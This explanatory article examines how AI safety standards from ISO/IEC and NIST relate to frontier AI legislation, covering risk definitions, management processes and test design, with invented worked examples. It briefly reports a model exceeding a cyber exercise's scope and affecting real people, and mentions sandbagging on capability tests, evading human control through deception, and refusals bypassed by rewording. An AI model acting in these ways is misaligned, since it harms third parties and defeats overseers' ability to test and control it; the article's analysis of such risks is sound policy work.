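# AI safety standards and whether frontier AI regulation should align with them

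## What a standard is and how it differs from a law

AI safety standards are documents that set out an agreed way to name, manage or test the risks of artificial intelligence. Following them is usually voluntary. Legislators in the European Union, California and elsewhere have passed laws on the most capable AI models, often called frontier models. Any such law must define what counts as dangerous and what a developer must do about it. Its drafters can take these definitions and requirements from existing standards or write their own. People who work on AI policy disagree about which is wiser, partly because of what standards contain and what they leave open.

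The entry *standard* (2013) in Electropedia, the online dictionary of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), gives the usual definition: a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body" that provides rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use. By contrast, a legislature can pass a statute by a bare majority, over the objections of the companies it will bind, and a regulator or court can then penalise anyone in the jurisdiction who breaks it. Compliance with standards is voluntary under World Trade Organization (WTO) rules, as the US government's International Trade Administration tells exporters. A standard gains force when a customer writes it into a contract or a legislature refers to it in a statute.

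A standard and a law can look much alike as documents. Standards bodies use the term "normative document" for both. *Concepts, terms, definitions*, a glossary from Croatia's standards body, HZN, applies the term to standards, codes of practice and regulations.

### Who writes standards

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is a private federation of national standards bodies with more than 250 active technical committees. A member can join each committee either as a participating member, which can vote, or as an observer, which can only follow the work and comment. According to ISO's *Consumers and Standards*, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) covers electrical technology, the International Telecommunication Union covers telecommunications, and ISO covers nearly everything else. A joint committee of ISO and the IEC, called JTC 1, covers information technology.

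SC 42, a subcommittee of JTC 1, handles AI standards and first met in April 2018. ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024) lists a chair and a committee manager from the American member body, and conveners of the five main working groups from Canada, the United States, Ireland, Japan and China. The European Committee for Standardization and its electrotechnical counterpart, together CEN-CENELEC, run their own AI committee, JTC 21, and SC 42 set up a group to co-operate with it.

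The US national member is the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private non-profit organisation. ANSI accredits the advisory groups that develop US positions for the international committees. The advisory group for SC 42 is the AI committee of INCITS, a US standards body for information technology. The committee's page, *AI*, lists officers who work for CertientAI, Google, Accenture and Microsoft.

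National bodies also adopt international standards as their own. ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard on managing AI within an organisation, in December 2023. India issued an identical text in July 2024 as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024), and SIST's *Information technology* (2026) is the Slovenian edition of the European version.

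The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is an agency of the US Department of Commerce, and its AI guidance does not bind companies. Elham Tabassi, who then led its work on trustworthy AI, told Congress in 2023 that NIST was a "non-regulatory agency" and that its AI Risk Management Framework, released that January, was voluntary (Tabassi, in *Balancing Knowledge and Governance*).

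The word "standard" is used loosely. White, in *The interplay between AI standards, regulations*, a report on a 2026 summit, counts the framework among NIST's "AI standards". But NIST, in *The International AI Standards Landscape* (2026), distinguishes the voluntary guidelines that agencies produce from standards, which need consensus and a recognised body's approval. NIST describes government agencies as one group of stakeholders among many in the American system. NIST staff sit on SC 42's working groups and contribute drafts and research, but they do not control the result.

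### How a committee reaches agreement

The ISO/IEC Directives, Part 1 (ISO/IEC, 2026) set out the same procedure for every subject. The main steps are as follows.

1. A national body, or another party with the right to do so, proposes a new project. Participating members normally have 12 weeks to vote. The project needs two-thirds of those voting and, in a committee of 17 or more participating members, at least five that will supply experts.
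2. A working group writes a draft. Its members, ISO explains, act as independent experts and not as national delegates.
3. The draft goes to the whole committee for at least eight weeks of comment. The committee must respond to every comment, and it revises and recirculates the text until the chair judges that there is consensus.
4. All national bodies vote on the resulting enquiry draft over 12 weeks. It passes if two-thirds of the participating members' votes are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.
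5. If the text then changes in substance, a final draft normally goes to a six-week vote under the same two conditions. Otherwise it can go straight to publication.

A draft can win two-thirds of the participating members' votes and still fail because more than a quarter of all votes are negative. Suppose 30 participating members and 10 other national bodies vote. If 20 of the 30 members vote in favour, the draft meets the two-thirds rule, but the ten votes against already make up a quarter of all 40 votes. One more negative vote from an outside body defeats the draft.

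ISO/IEC define consensus as general agreement without sustained opposition, on substantial issues, from any important part of the interests concerned. It does not require unanimity. The committee's leadership decides whether opposition meets that description, and must try in good faith to resolve the objection. Objectors can appeal but have no veto. A project lapses automatically if it has not reached the final approval stage after 36 months, unless the committee obtains a single extension of up to a year.

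A text that has to get through this process tends to contain what firms and countries with different practices can all accept. This is probably one reason so many standards prescribe a procedure and let the user set its target.

### Four kinds of standard

Lawyers and engineers often misunderstand each other about "standards" because the word covers documents with quite different purposes. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024), a policy paper on the state-backed institutes that study and test advanced AI, classifies standards by purpose, using a taxonomy from Christopher Thomas and Florian Ostmann. A slightly simpler version with four kinds is enough for questions of safety.

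A **vocabulary standard** fixes the meaning of words. ISO/IEC 22989, published in 2022, does this for AI. INCITS adopted it for the United States in 2023, according to *INCITS/ISO/IEC 22989:2022 (2023)* (Schirn, 2025). It defines an AI system as an engineered system that generates outputs such as content or decisions for human-defined objectives. Small differences in such wording can matter to a law. NIST presents this definition alongside one from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which also covers systems with "implicit objectives". A system whose objectives nobody had spelled out would fit the OECD wording more easily than the ISO/IEC wording.

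A **management process standard** lists what an organisation must do to control its risks: assign responsibility, set objectives, assess risks, keep records, audit, and correct problems. The AI example is ISO/IEC 42001, which sets requirements for establishing, maintaining and continually improving an AI management system (ISO/IEC, 2023).

A **test method standard** specifies how to run a test so that others can reproduce the result. ISO/IEC 4213, for instance, covers ways to measure how well an AI system classifies things. ISO/IEC 42119, a related series on testing, includes two parts on red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail or misbehave. A test method produces a number or a finding but does not define what result is good enough.

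A **performance requirement** does settle that, because it names a result the product must reach and leaves the maker to decide how. Under the WTO's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade*, governments should base binding product rules on performance rather than design wherever appropriate. For frontier models, the example has to be a proposed one. The 2024 paper on safety institutes suggests that a group of like-minded countries might standardise "safety thresholds". A hypothetical rule could require a model to refuse at least a stated share of a fixed set of dangerous requests.

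According to the same paper, standards bodies worked first on vocabulary and then on management processes, and still had much to do on measurement and performance. Two years later, at the summit that White reported on, the OECD economist Luis Aranda said that standards describe what good looks like but "don't tell you how to measure good."

### Why a process standard fixes no level of safety

An example from outside AI is ISO 14001, a management standard for an organisation's effects on the environment. The final draft of its 2026 edition, ISO's *Environmental management systems*, contains no specific criteria for environmental performance. Two organisations that do similar work can both conform even if their performance goals and technology differ. The draft also states that adopting the standard does not in itself guarantee the best environmental outcome.

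Under such standards, the organisation sets its own objectives, plans how to meet them, carries out the plan, checks the results and corrects what went wrong. An assessor judges whether it has done these things, but the organisation largely decides how demanding its objectives are.

ISO management standards share a common structure and core text, so the same reasoning applies to AI. One developer might release a model only if, in tests, it gives a novice no more help with a dangerous virus than a good library would. Another might accept much more help than that. If each writes down its criterion, names a responsible executive, runs its tests and audits itself every year, both could conform to the same process standard, though the second runs a much larger risk. AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* draws a related distinction between that standard, which mainly concerns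 organisational practices, and the EU's AI Act, which concerns the development and use of individual AI systems.

Process standards still have substance. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compared international risk management standards with frontier safety frameworks, the policies that developers publish on severe risks from their most capable models. The company frameworks had concrete features that the standards lacked, such as stated capability levels that trigger safeguards, but they often did not explain why the company had chosen a particular threshold. The standards emphasized justifying such choices, although they were abstract and had not been designed for frontier AI. A good process standard would oblige each of the two imaginary developers to defend its criterion, but would not oblige them to reach the same one.

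### Capability, behaviour and harm

Whoever sets a level must decide whether it applies to a model's capabilities, its behaviour or the harm that results. If a model can help design a pathogen, it has that capability whether or not anyone asks for help. Supplying the design when a user asks is a behaviour. If someone then makes and releases the pathogen and people fall ill, the outbreak is the harm.

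In practice, capability, behaviour and harm do not always occur together. Training a model to refuse such requests suppresses the behaviour, at least until a user finds a wording that gets past the refusal, but it leaves the capability in place. A model can give a design to a curious student who has no laboratory and no ill intent, and no harm follows. Outbreaks also happen without the involvement of any AI model.

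A rule about capability can apply before a developer releases anything. But it also applies to models whose refusals work well and to models whose biological knowledge is mainly useful for vaccines. Testing is also difficult, because a model may have an ability that the testers did not draw out.

A rule about behaviour applies to the model as users encounter it, including its safeguards. It can also cover conduct that nobody requested, such as a model evading its developer's control. Test results depend heavily on which requests and situations the testers try, and they may not hold if someone later removes the safeguards.

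Harm is the easiest of the three to state, since a statute can give a number of deaths or a sum of money. But a rule that applies only after the harm has occurred comes too late for the victims, and a court must still work out how much the model contributed. Legislators therefore tend to write about the risk of harm, which again has to be estimated. The estimate depends on how many people with bad intentions would ask the model for help, how often it would comply, how much its answer would add to what they already knew, and whether they could carry out the rest of the work. A laboratory test helps estimate one or two of these factors. Ziosi and colleagues found that company frameworks often didn't explicitly state how they got from test results to the severity and likelihood of harm.

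Actual definitions mix the three. California's SB 53, for example, defines catastrophic risk by both the size of the harm and specified kinds of model conduct.

### Frontier models and the choice before legislators

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time, so a model that qualifies one year may not qualify the next. Some researchers also include danger in the definition. The 2024 paper on safety institutes follows Markus Anderljung and colleagues, who in 2023 defined frontier AI as highly capable foundation models (large models that people can adapt to many tasks) that "could exhibit sufficiently dangerous capabilities". That definition fits the policy concern, but it is hard to use in a law to determine which models are covered, because a company would have to know what counts as dangerous before it knew whether the law applied. Legislators often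 use the amount of computing power spent on training instead. A developer can calculate that before running any safety tests, though it does not measure what the model can do.

Once a law has specified which models it covers, its drafters can take definitions and duties from standards, so that a developer meets the law by doing what a committee such as SC 42 has agreed. Alternatively, the legislature can write a bespoke definition for that statute alone. If the law relies on standards, it depends on work that others must finish. White reports that some European organisations say they cannot comply with the AI Act effectively without the standards they were promised. Bespoke drafting avoids waiting for standards, but the legislature then has to answer technical questions itself or leave them to regulators and courts.

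A law can combine its own rules with standards, and the four kinds of standard make such combinations easier to design. A legislature could define the harm itself and take the test method from a standard. It could state a broad duty and treat compliance with a named standard as enough to meet it, as the EU does through its "presumption of conformity". Or it could use the ISO/IEC definition of an AI system and still set its own limit on how much help a model may give with a pathogen.

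## Standards for managing the risks of AI

Most of the standards that bear on severe AI risk are process standards. ISO 31000 covers managing any kind of risk in any organisation, and ISO/IEC 23894 applies it to AI. ISO/IEC Guide 51 is guidance for committees on how to address safety when they write other standards. ISO/IEC 42001 covers the management system within which an organisation does this work for AI. NIST's own framework borrows from ISO's. These documents explain in some detail how a developer should reach a decision about a dangerous model, but they set no numerical limit on acceptable risk.

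### Two definitions of risk

ISO 31000 defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". ISO 14971, a standard for medical devices, defines it as a combination of "the probability of occurrence of harm and the severity of that harm", and Guide 51 uses the same wording. Ziosi and colleagues found that frontier model developers tend not to state which definition they use.

The ISO 31000 definition ties risk to the organisation's objectives. The effects on those objectives can be good or bad, so a product selling far better than expected is also a risk. An epidemic that someone starts with a model's help counts as a risk to the developer because public safety is one of its objectives, or because lawsuits and a ruined reputation would hinder its other objectives. A developer with narrower objectives therefore has fewer risks to manage under this definition. Under the ISO 14971 definition,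 the harm to people who fall ill counts regardless of the developer's objectives.

The definition based on harm needs a rule for combining probability with severity, and the simplest is to multiply them. Multiplying gives 100 expected deaths a year both for a product fault that reliably kills 100 people a year and for a one in 10,000 chance each year of an event that kills a million. Few people would regard these as the same problem, but the definition doesn't settle which is worse. The probability is also very hard to estimate for frontier AI, because there is no long record of accidents.

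NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) defines risk as a composite measure of an event's probability and the size of its consequences. It follows ISO 31000 in counting positive consequences as well as negative ones. A statute that requires a developer to keep "risk" low could therefore mean different things depending on which document's definition applies. If benefits count, a developer can argue that a model's value to medicine offsets some of its danger.

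### The ISO process from criteria to treatment

ISO 31000 has two main parts. The first covers how an organisation sets its policy on risk, assigns responsibilities and resources, and reviews these arrangements. Senior management is ultimately responsible, and separate oversight bodies check its work. The second part is a process for dealing with particular risks, and ISO/IEC 23894 follows the same process for AI.

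1. The organisation sets the scope and context, including the system's purpose and the setting in which people will use it. It also chooses its risk criteria.
2. It identifies risks. This means finding and describing what could foreseeably go wrong, where the danger comes from, whom it could affect, and how reliable the organisation's own information is.
3. It analyses each risk by examining the likelihood, the consequences and how well existing controls work, and so arrives at a level of risk.
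4. It evaluates the risk by comparing that level with its criteria. It may then decide to act, to investigate further or to leave things as they are.
5. It treats the risk by removing the source, lowering the likelihood or limiting the consequences. If the remaining risk, called residual risk, is still unacceptable, it treats the risk again.

The word "evaluation" causes confusion because AI developers use it for a test of what a model can do, which is part of the analysis in step 3, while in the ISO vocabulary it means the judgement in step 4. A law that required an "evaluation" without defining the term could leave a developer unsure whether to run a test or make a decision.

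Much depends on the criteria in step 1. Under ISO/IEC 23894, an organisation should consider how to define and measure consequences and likelihood, determine the level of risk, keep its measurements consistent, and deal with several risks that combine or follow one another. Each organisation answers these questions for itself. In aviation, by contrast, every manufacturer works to the same limit, which Ziosi and colleagues give as fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or about one in 114,155 years of continuous flying.

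Guide 51 is meant for people who draft standards, so developers would mostly encounter it indirectly, through those standards. It ranks ways of reducing risk in order of priority: inherently safe design, then guards and protective devices, then information for the user. For a language model, safe design might mean leaving detailed work on dangerous pathogens out of the training data, while filters and refusals would be the guards. Warnings, which rank last, are nearly useless against deliberate misuse because someone planning an attack will ignore them. Under Guide 51, organisations also evaluate a risk both before and after they apply protective measures. This separates the decision about which safeguards a model needs from the decision about whether to release it with those safeguards in place, which developers can easily confuse.

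An outside auditor can certify a company against ISO/IEC 42001 because it contains requirements, unlike ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894, which contain only guidance. Risk management is only one part of the system that the auditor examines. A regulator can easily check a certificate without knowing any biology or running any tests, but the certificate covers only the company's management.

### A biological risk worked through the process

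The following hypothetical example applies ISO/IEC 23894 to a new model that its developer suspects could raise the chance of a biological attack. All the numbers are invented.

The developer plans to offer the model to the public as a chat service. It expects vaccine researchers to find the model useful and worries that others will misuse it. The criterion it chooses is a limit on how much the model can increase the yearly chance of an attack that kills at least 1,000 people.

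To identify the risk, the developer asks biologists to describe how an attack might happen. They settle on a scenario in which someone with little training uses the model to find out why laboratory steps keep failing.

The analysis then needs several estimates. The developer assumes that 20 people or groups in the world seriously attempt such an attack each year and that half of them would turn to this model. Without it, each has a one in 10,000 chance of success. With its full help, each has a chance of three in 10,000. The added risk is roughly

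20 × 0.5 × (0.0003 − 0.0001) = 0.002 per year,

or one in 500.

The developer judges the added risk too high and treats it by training the model to refuse and adding a filter. Together, these measures stop three-quarters of the people who try to get help, which lowers the added risk to 0.0005 a year, or one in 2,000.

Suppose two developers, North and South, have the same model, safeguards and risk estimates. North accepts an added risk of at most one in 10,000 a year, so it withholds the model, while South accepts up to one in 1,000 and releases it. Each chose its criterion in advance, gave reasons for it, consulted experts, recorded its analysis and had senior managers approve the result. Both have therefore followed ISO/IEC 23894, and if the rest of their management is as orderly, both could also be certified under ISO/IEC 42001.

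South can defend its looser limit by citing the lives that faster vaccine research might save, because positive consequences count under ISO/IEC 23894. North can answer that the people who would die in an attack never agreed to the trade-off. More testing would not resolve this disagreement because it is about values.

North and South could also have disagreed about the facts. If 200 people a year attempt an attack rather than 20, the added risk after safeguards is one in 200, and South should withhold the model too. The number of people attempting attacks has to come from intelligence about terrorists and criminals. The ISO process still helps, because organisations must use the best available information, should combine several techniques when events are highly uncertain, and should admit what they do not know. A regulator who read the two files could see that North and South agree on the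 science but that South tolerates ten times as much risk. To make them reach the same decision, a legislature would have to set the limit itself or appoint someone to set it.

### NIST's framework and its generative AI profile

In the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, Congress directed NIST to produce a framework for managing AI risk. NIST held three workshops and took public comments on two drafts before releasing it. The framework divides risk management into four functions.

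- Govern covers policies, responsibilities and the culture of the organisation. It applies throughout, while the other three can apply to a particular system.
- Map means establishing the context in which people will use a system and finding its risks.
- Measure means assessing those risks, by testing and by other methods.
- Manage means deciding which risks matter most and acting on them, including deciding whether the project should go ahead.

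NIST's framework fits the ISO process closely. Its map function roughly covers ISO's context and identification steps, measure covers analysis, and manage covers evaluation and treatment. NIST has published "crosswalks", tables that match its framework to other documents, and one of the first two was for ISO/IEC 23894. A developer that already follows either the NIST framework or the ISO standard should find the other familiar.

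Like ISO's standards, the framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance", meaning an organisation's readiness to bear risk in pursuit of its objectives. Where laws, regulators or industry guidelines set limits, the organisation should follow them. Otherwise, it should define a reasonable tolerance of its own. NIST acknowledges that the framework may not yet be usable where nobody has worked out what the tolerance should be, as is arguably the case for severe misuse of frontier models.

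NIST advises organisations to stop developing and deploying an AI system that presents unacceptable risks, for example because severe harms are occurring or "catastrophic risks are present", until they can manage those risks sufficiently. As a binding rule, this would be stricter than most proposed legislation. But each organisation judges for itself whether a catastrophic risk is present and what counts as sufficient, so two organisations could act differently and both say they had followed the advice.

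NIST can supplement the framework with profiles, which apply it to a particular technology or sector. In July 2024 it released one for generative AI, NIST AI 600-1. An online summary, *NIST AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 + Generative AI Profile*, lists the twelve risks in the profile. The first, "CBRN information", concerns models that make it easier to obtain information or design help for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The others include false statements that a model presents as fact, breaches of privacy, and harm to the environment.

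The CBRN entry is useful to a legislature because it names a dangerous capability in a government document that applies across industries, but it is less useful as a definition. Summarising a textbook chapter on anthrax and correcting a terrorist's laboratory procedure both make information easier to obtain, but only the second would justify holding back a model's release. NIST's page on the *AI Risk Management Framework* describes the profile as proposing actions that fit an organisation's own "goals and priorities", so the developer again decides how serious the help must be to justify withholding a model.

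NIST is revising version 1.0, according to the same page, which offers no replacement for download. NIST had planned a formal review by 2028. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, according to NIST's *Executive Summary* of the framework. Those deletions need not affect the passage on catastrophic risk. In April 2026 NIST published a concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure. The profile will guide operators of that infrastructure rather than developers of frontier models.

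According to Dickey's *AI by any other name?*, President Trump ordered federal agencies on 29 September 2026 to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", though existing legal definitions stay as they are for now. NIST's main page on the subject is now titled *Super intelligence* but still links to the "AI Risk Management Framework" under its old name. These changes matter to anyone drafting a law that protects companies for following the framework, because they must decide whether the law refers to version 1.0 or to whatever NIST publishes next.

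### Draft guidance on deliberate misuse

NIST addressed the concerns of frontier regulation more directly in a draft called NIST AI 800-1. The second public version is *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025). The U.S. AI Safety Institute, a part of NIST since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, wrote it mainly for the companies that first develop such models.

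The draft takes its definition of a dual-use foundation model from an executive order that President Biden issued in 2023. The model must have at least tens of billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. It must also perform at a high level, or be easy to modify so that it does, on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order gives three examples:

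- substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to make, acquire or use CBRN weapons;
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting weaknesses automatically;
- evading human control through deception or concealment.

This is much more specific than anything in ISO 31000 or ISO/IEC 23894. A tester could at least design an experiment around the first example by giving novices a laboratory task with and without the model. But the draft doesn't quantify "substantially", so the tester would still have to decide how large a difference matters. The third example describes a behaviour more than a capability, and the rest of the draft hardly addresses it. The draft covers deliberate misuse by people and excludes accidental harm, so a developer could follow the guidance in full and still have no plan for a model that deceives its own operators.

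The draft has seven objectives. A developer should identify possible misuse, plan how to manage it, protect the model from theft or other unauthorised access, measure the risk, reduce it before release, monitor for misuse afterwards, and disclose how it does these things. The recommended practices under each objective are examples, and developers can choose others they consider proportionate.

The institute acknowledged several difficulties. An attack usually requires a chain of tasks, and a model may help with only some of them. Testers cannot safely imitate a terrorist, and the companies may lack access to closely guarded knowledge about weapons. Cheap early tests may suggest a danger that more realistic tests do not confirm. Models that refuse a harmful request often comply if the user rewords it. In the worked example, each of these problems would make one of the numbers less certain,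 such as the gain in a novice's chance of success or the share of attackers whom the safeguards stop.

The draft applies to marginal risk, the additional risk that a model introduces. The first version, from 2024, told developers to compare the help a model gives an attacker with the attacker's alternatives, but did not adopt the term. The Frontier Model Forum (2024), a non-profit organisation that AI developers support, asked the institute to clarify whether it meant a marginal approach. The Forum reasoned that search engines can also retrieve dangerous information, so a tester should measure what the model adds. It accepted that an absolute measure may suit other problems better. For example, users need to know if a system is biased, whatever its competitors do.

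Marginal risk is a reasonable idea, but it depends on the baseline. Suppose three companies release equally capable models, one after another. If the baseline includes every model already available, the second and third companies can truthfully report a low marginal risk, even if the first model made an attack much more likely. If the baseline is the world before any such model existed, all three have to account for the whole increase. A law that adopted the term would need to specify the baseline, or companies would have a reason to choose the one that suits them.

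The Forum also warned that publishing full details of tests could help attackers and spoil the tests if they ended up in future training data. It suggested releasing some test questions and keeping others secret. The Forum has an obvious interest in limiting disclosure, but the risk is real.

A legislature could borrow the text of NIST AI 800-1 today, but it is still a draft that NIST has not approved in final form. NIST accepted public comments on the second version until 15 March 2025 (*Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*), and the timeline kept by Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks technology regulation, ends with the close of that consultation. President Trump had revoked the underlying executive order in January 2025, within days of the draft's release. A March 2026 update to Werner (2024), *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use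 AI Models*, describes the guide as still an active initiative as of August 2025.

### A profile for general-purpose models

Researchers outside government have tried to adapt the general guidance to the largest models. Barrett, Newman and colleagues, most of whom worked at the University of California, Berkeley, adapted both NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 23894 in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025). No standards body has approved the profile, but a developer can use it to help follow more official documents.

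The Berkeley profile keeps NIST's four functions and adds instructions under their numbered subdivisions. NIST's framework has the organisation determine its risk tolerance, while the profile directs a developer to set thresholds that prevent unacceptable risks. NIST also asks for a decision on whether a project should proceed. Under the profile, the developer must review all the high-priority steps before each major stage or investment in a cutting-edge model. North and South decided about release after they had built their model, but a developer following the profile would also have considered whether to proceed before paying for the training run.

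Other high-priority steps include using adversarial testers to look for dangerous capabilities, releasing a model in stages, and tracking important risks even if nobody can yet measure them. The last step is sensible, since a company that manages only the risks it can measure may neglect the largest ones. The profile's list of severe harms covers dangerous behaviour by AI systems as well as misuse. It includes cyber and CBRN weapons, harmful manipulation of people, and a loss of human understanding and control of an AI system.

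The 2025 version added material on "sandbagging", in which a model performs worse on a test of dangerous capabilities than it could. If the model in the biological example did this, the estimate that it raises a novice's chance of success to three in 10,000 would be too low, and the error would carry through every later step.

The profile's summary uses NIST's passage about stopping when catastrophic risks are present to illustrate what it means by a threshold. A developer still has to work out where that threshold lies.

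### How the standards compare with company frameworks

Several leading developers have written their own thresholds in frontier safety frameworks. In October 2025, Ziosi and colleagues compared the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with ISO 31000, ISO/IEC 23894 and Guide 51, using ISO 14971 as a further point of comparison. They chose these companies because their frameworks were among the longest established, not as a judgement of quality. For each stage of risk management, they noted what each group of documents had that the other lacked.

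| Stage | Often missing from company frameworks | Often missing from standards | Recommendation of Ziosi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation | A commitment of sufficient resources | Channels for reporting serious incidents; testing by outsiders | Separate management from oversight and define when outside experts take part |
| Criteria | Reasons for the thresholds; a link to likelihood and severity | Criteria suited to models with no single purpose | Justify each threshold and make levels comparable across different risks |
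| Identification | A stated definition of risk; a method for finding risks beyond a preset list | Techniques with a record of use on frontier AI | State the definition and baseline, and explain how the process finds new risks |
| Analysis | A way to turn test results into estimates of risk | Early indicators that trigger deeper testing | Use several methods and show how their results combine |
| Decision and treatment | Details of how managers weigh evidence and carry out safeguards | Safeguards specific to AI, such as misuse filters and staged release | List the possible decisions in advance and assess the risk that remains |

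The comparison rests on published documents. Ziosi and colleagues acknowledge that companies may do some of the missing work internally, so a gap in a framework does not prove that the company skips that work. A company can also publish a careful procedure and apply it carelessly. The memo is therefore better evidence of what outsiders can check than of which company is safest.

The entry on criteria reflects a mismatch between risk management standards and general-purpose models. The standards usually begin with a product's intended use. The maker of an infusion pump, for example, knows roughly who will use it, where, and for what. A general-purpose model has no single intended use, so its developer has trouble describing the context at all in step 1 of the ISO process. Ziosi and colleagues suggest partial remedies, since a developer knows how its own staff use a model and can learn about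 outside uses through contracts and monitoring after release. But monitoring comes too late to inform the decision to release the model.

Being able to compare thresholds also matters to regulators. A company may have a top level for biological weapons and another for models that automate AI research, but nobody outside the company can tell whether the two represent the same amount of risk. Ziosi and colleagues also found that company thresholds tend to be qualitative, often describing a catastrophic scenario the company wants to prevent without stating how likely it may become. They recommend tying every threshold to both severity and likelihood, and referring to established thresholds from other fields where they exist. Critics could object that this would produce false precision. In the biological example, whose figures are invented, a tenfold error in the number of attackers changes the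 decision, and an exact-looking final figure can hide that error. Ziosi and colleagues would accept either a quantitative or a qualitative approach, but they ask developers to explain their choice and how they dealt with uncertainty.

SC 42 has begun work that could fill some of the gaps in the standards. One project, ISO's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Data elements for reporting AI system incidents*, covers what an incident report should contain. Agreement on this would make reports from different companies easier to compare, though it would not by itself require anyone to report.

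James Gealy of the French organisation SaferAI, the second author of the comparison, is also leading a preliminary work item at SC 42 on the safety of AI models, systems and applications, according to Z/Yen's *James Gealy On AI Safety Standards For Frontier Models* (2026). A preliminary work item comes before the formal proposal that national bodies vote on, so it may never become a standard. The work item's title is broad enough to include capability thresholds, but the committee could instead produce another process standard and leave the thresholds to developers.

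## Standards for testing AI models

A capability threshold can serve as a rule only if two competent testers would usually agree on whether a model has crossed it. ISO 31000 and NIST's risk framework let each organisation choose its own tests and risk criteria. A test standard would narrow the choice of tests. It would have to specify the tasks, the tools and effort the tester may use, the baseline for comparison, the scoring, and the treatment of statistical uncertainty.

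### What a test standard has to fix

Many tests of language models are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a common scoring method. NIST distinguishes this kind of testing, which uses prompts chosen in advance, from red teaming. A benchmark's tasks have to represent the ability that matters. A multiple-choice exam in virology is easy to run, but a model could do well on it and still be little help to someone trying to work out why their cell cultures keep dying. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), by the international network of government AI institutes (NAAIMES), advises testers to define the ability they want to measure before they pick a benchmark. It warns that automatic scoring leads testers to favour abilities that a machine can grade easily.

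Models often perform badly until someone finds the right prompt or lets them reason for longer. Testers call this work capability elicitation, and testers who do too little of it will underestimate the model. The network suggests tuning prompts on 70 to 80% of the tasks and reporting a score only from the rest, which the tester must not look at during tuning. It wants every model scored the same way but not always given the same prompts, because a prompt that works well for one model may work badly for another. This makes prompting hard to standardize, since uniform prompts are easy to repeat but may miss what a model can do, while finding the best prompt for each model depends on the tester's skill.

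Tools can also make the test dangerous. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 internet access during a hacking exercise because a real attacker would have it. The model's usual cyber safeguards were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). After the incident, AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and tightened internet access before resuming most of its work, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Scores from before and after the change may not be comparable.

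The baseline can be people without AI, people with a search engine, or other models. Version 1.0 of AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the AI industry consortium MLCommons, grades models against several of the best small open models of the time. If MLCommons switched to safer reference models, an unchanged model could get a worse grade.

Scoring rules also have to specify how to count refusals. Suppose a model refuses 60 of 100 tasks and completes 20 of the other 40. It scores 20% if refusals count as failures and 50% if the tester leaves them out. The lower score reflects how the model performs for ordinary users, and the higher one is closer to how it would perform for an attacker who got past the refusals.

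NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published in February 2026, distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy across the wider set of similar questions. The second figure is less certain, because a different selection of questions might have given a different score. A difference between two models can therefore be statistically significant for the benchmark but not for the wider set. A regulator would normally care about accuracy on the wider set, because attackers will not limit themselves to the benchmark's questions.

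### One model on both sides of a threshold

Suppose a law imposes extra duties on any model that solves at least 30 percentage points more of a set of laboratory problems than novices solve without AI. All the figures here are invented. The test has 100 problems, and the model has a 20% chance of solving each one on any single attempt. The tester counts a problem as solved if at least one of *k* independent attempts succeeds, so the model's expected score is

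1 − 0.8^*k*.

Novices solve 10% of the problems with a textbook and 25% with internet search.

| Attempts per problem | Model's score | Lead over novices with a textbook | Lead over novices with internet search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 10 points (below threshold) | −5 points (below) |
| 3 | 49% | 39 points (above) | 24 points (below) |
| 5 | 67% | 57 points (above) | 42 points (above) |

With three attempts, whether the model crosses the threshold depends on whether the novices had internet access. If they did, the result also differs between three attempts and five.

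The number of attempts a test should allow a model depends on the attacker. Someone writing malicious software can run five versions and keep the one that works. A novice in a laboratory may have no way to tell which of five answers is correct, and trying each could take weeks. Repetition also matters in tests of behaviour. Mythos 5 exceeded its remit in 21% of AISI's runs, so a single run would have had about a 79% chance of missing the problem. Ten independent runs would have about a 90% chance of revealing it at least once.

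The formula assumes that all the problems are equally hard for the model. If the model always solved the same 20 of 100 problems and never solved the rest, it would score 20% however often it tried. An average score does not distinguish these cases. NIST found that a group of models averaged about 83% on two sets of tasks, one about reading tables and one about logical fallacies, but answered each table question more consistently than each fallacy question. NIST recommends a statistical method, the generalized linear mixed model, that estimates this kind of variation but requires extra assumptions about the data.

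The model's score is also subject to sampling error. With three attempts and 100 problems, the 95% confidence interval is about 10 points either way. Even if the baselines are exactly right, the model's lead is therefore between 29 and 49 points over novices with a textbook, and between 14 and 34 over novices with internet search. Both ranges include the 30-point limit, so with either baseline, the regulator could not prove that the model is over the limit and the developer could not prove that it is under. A standard can prescribe the calculation, but a legislature has to decide which of them has the burden of proof. Tuning prompts on 75 of the problems would leave only 25 for the final score and widen the interval to about 20 points either way.

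### International standards and NIST drafts

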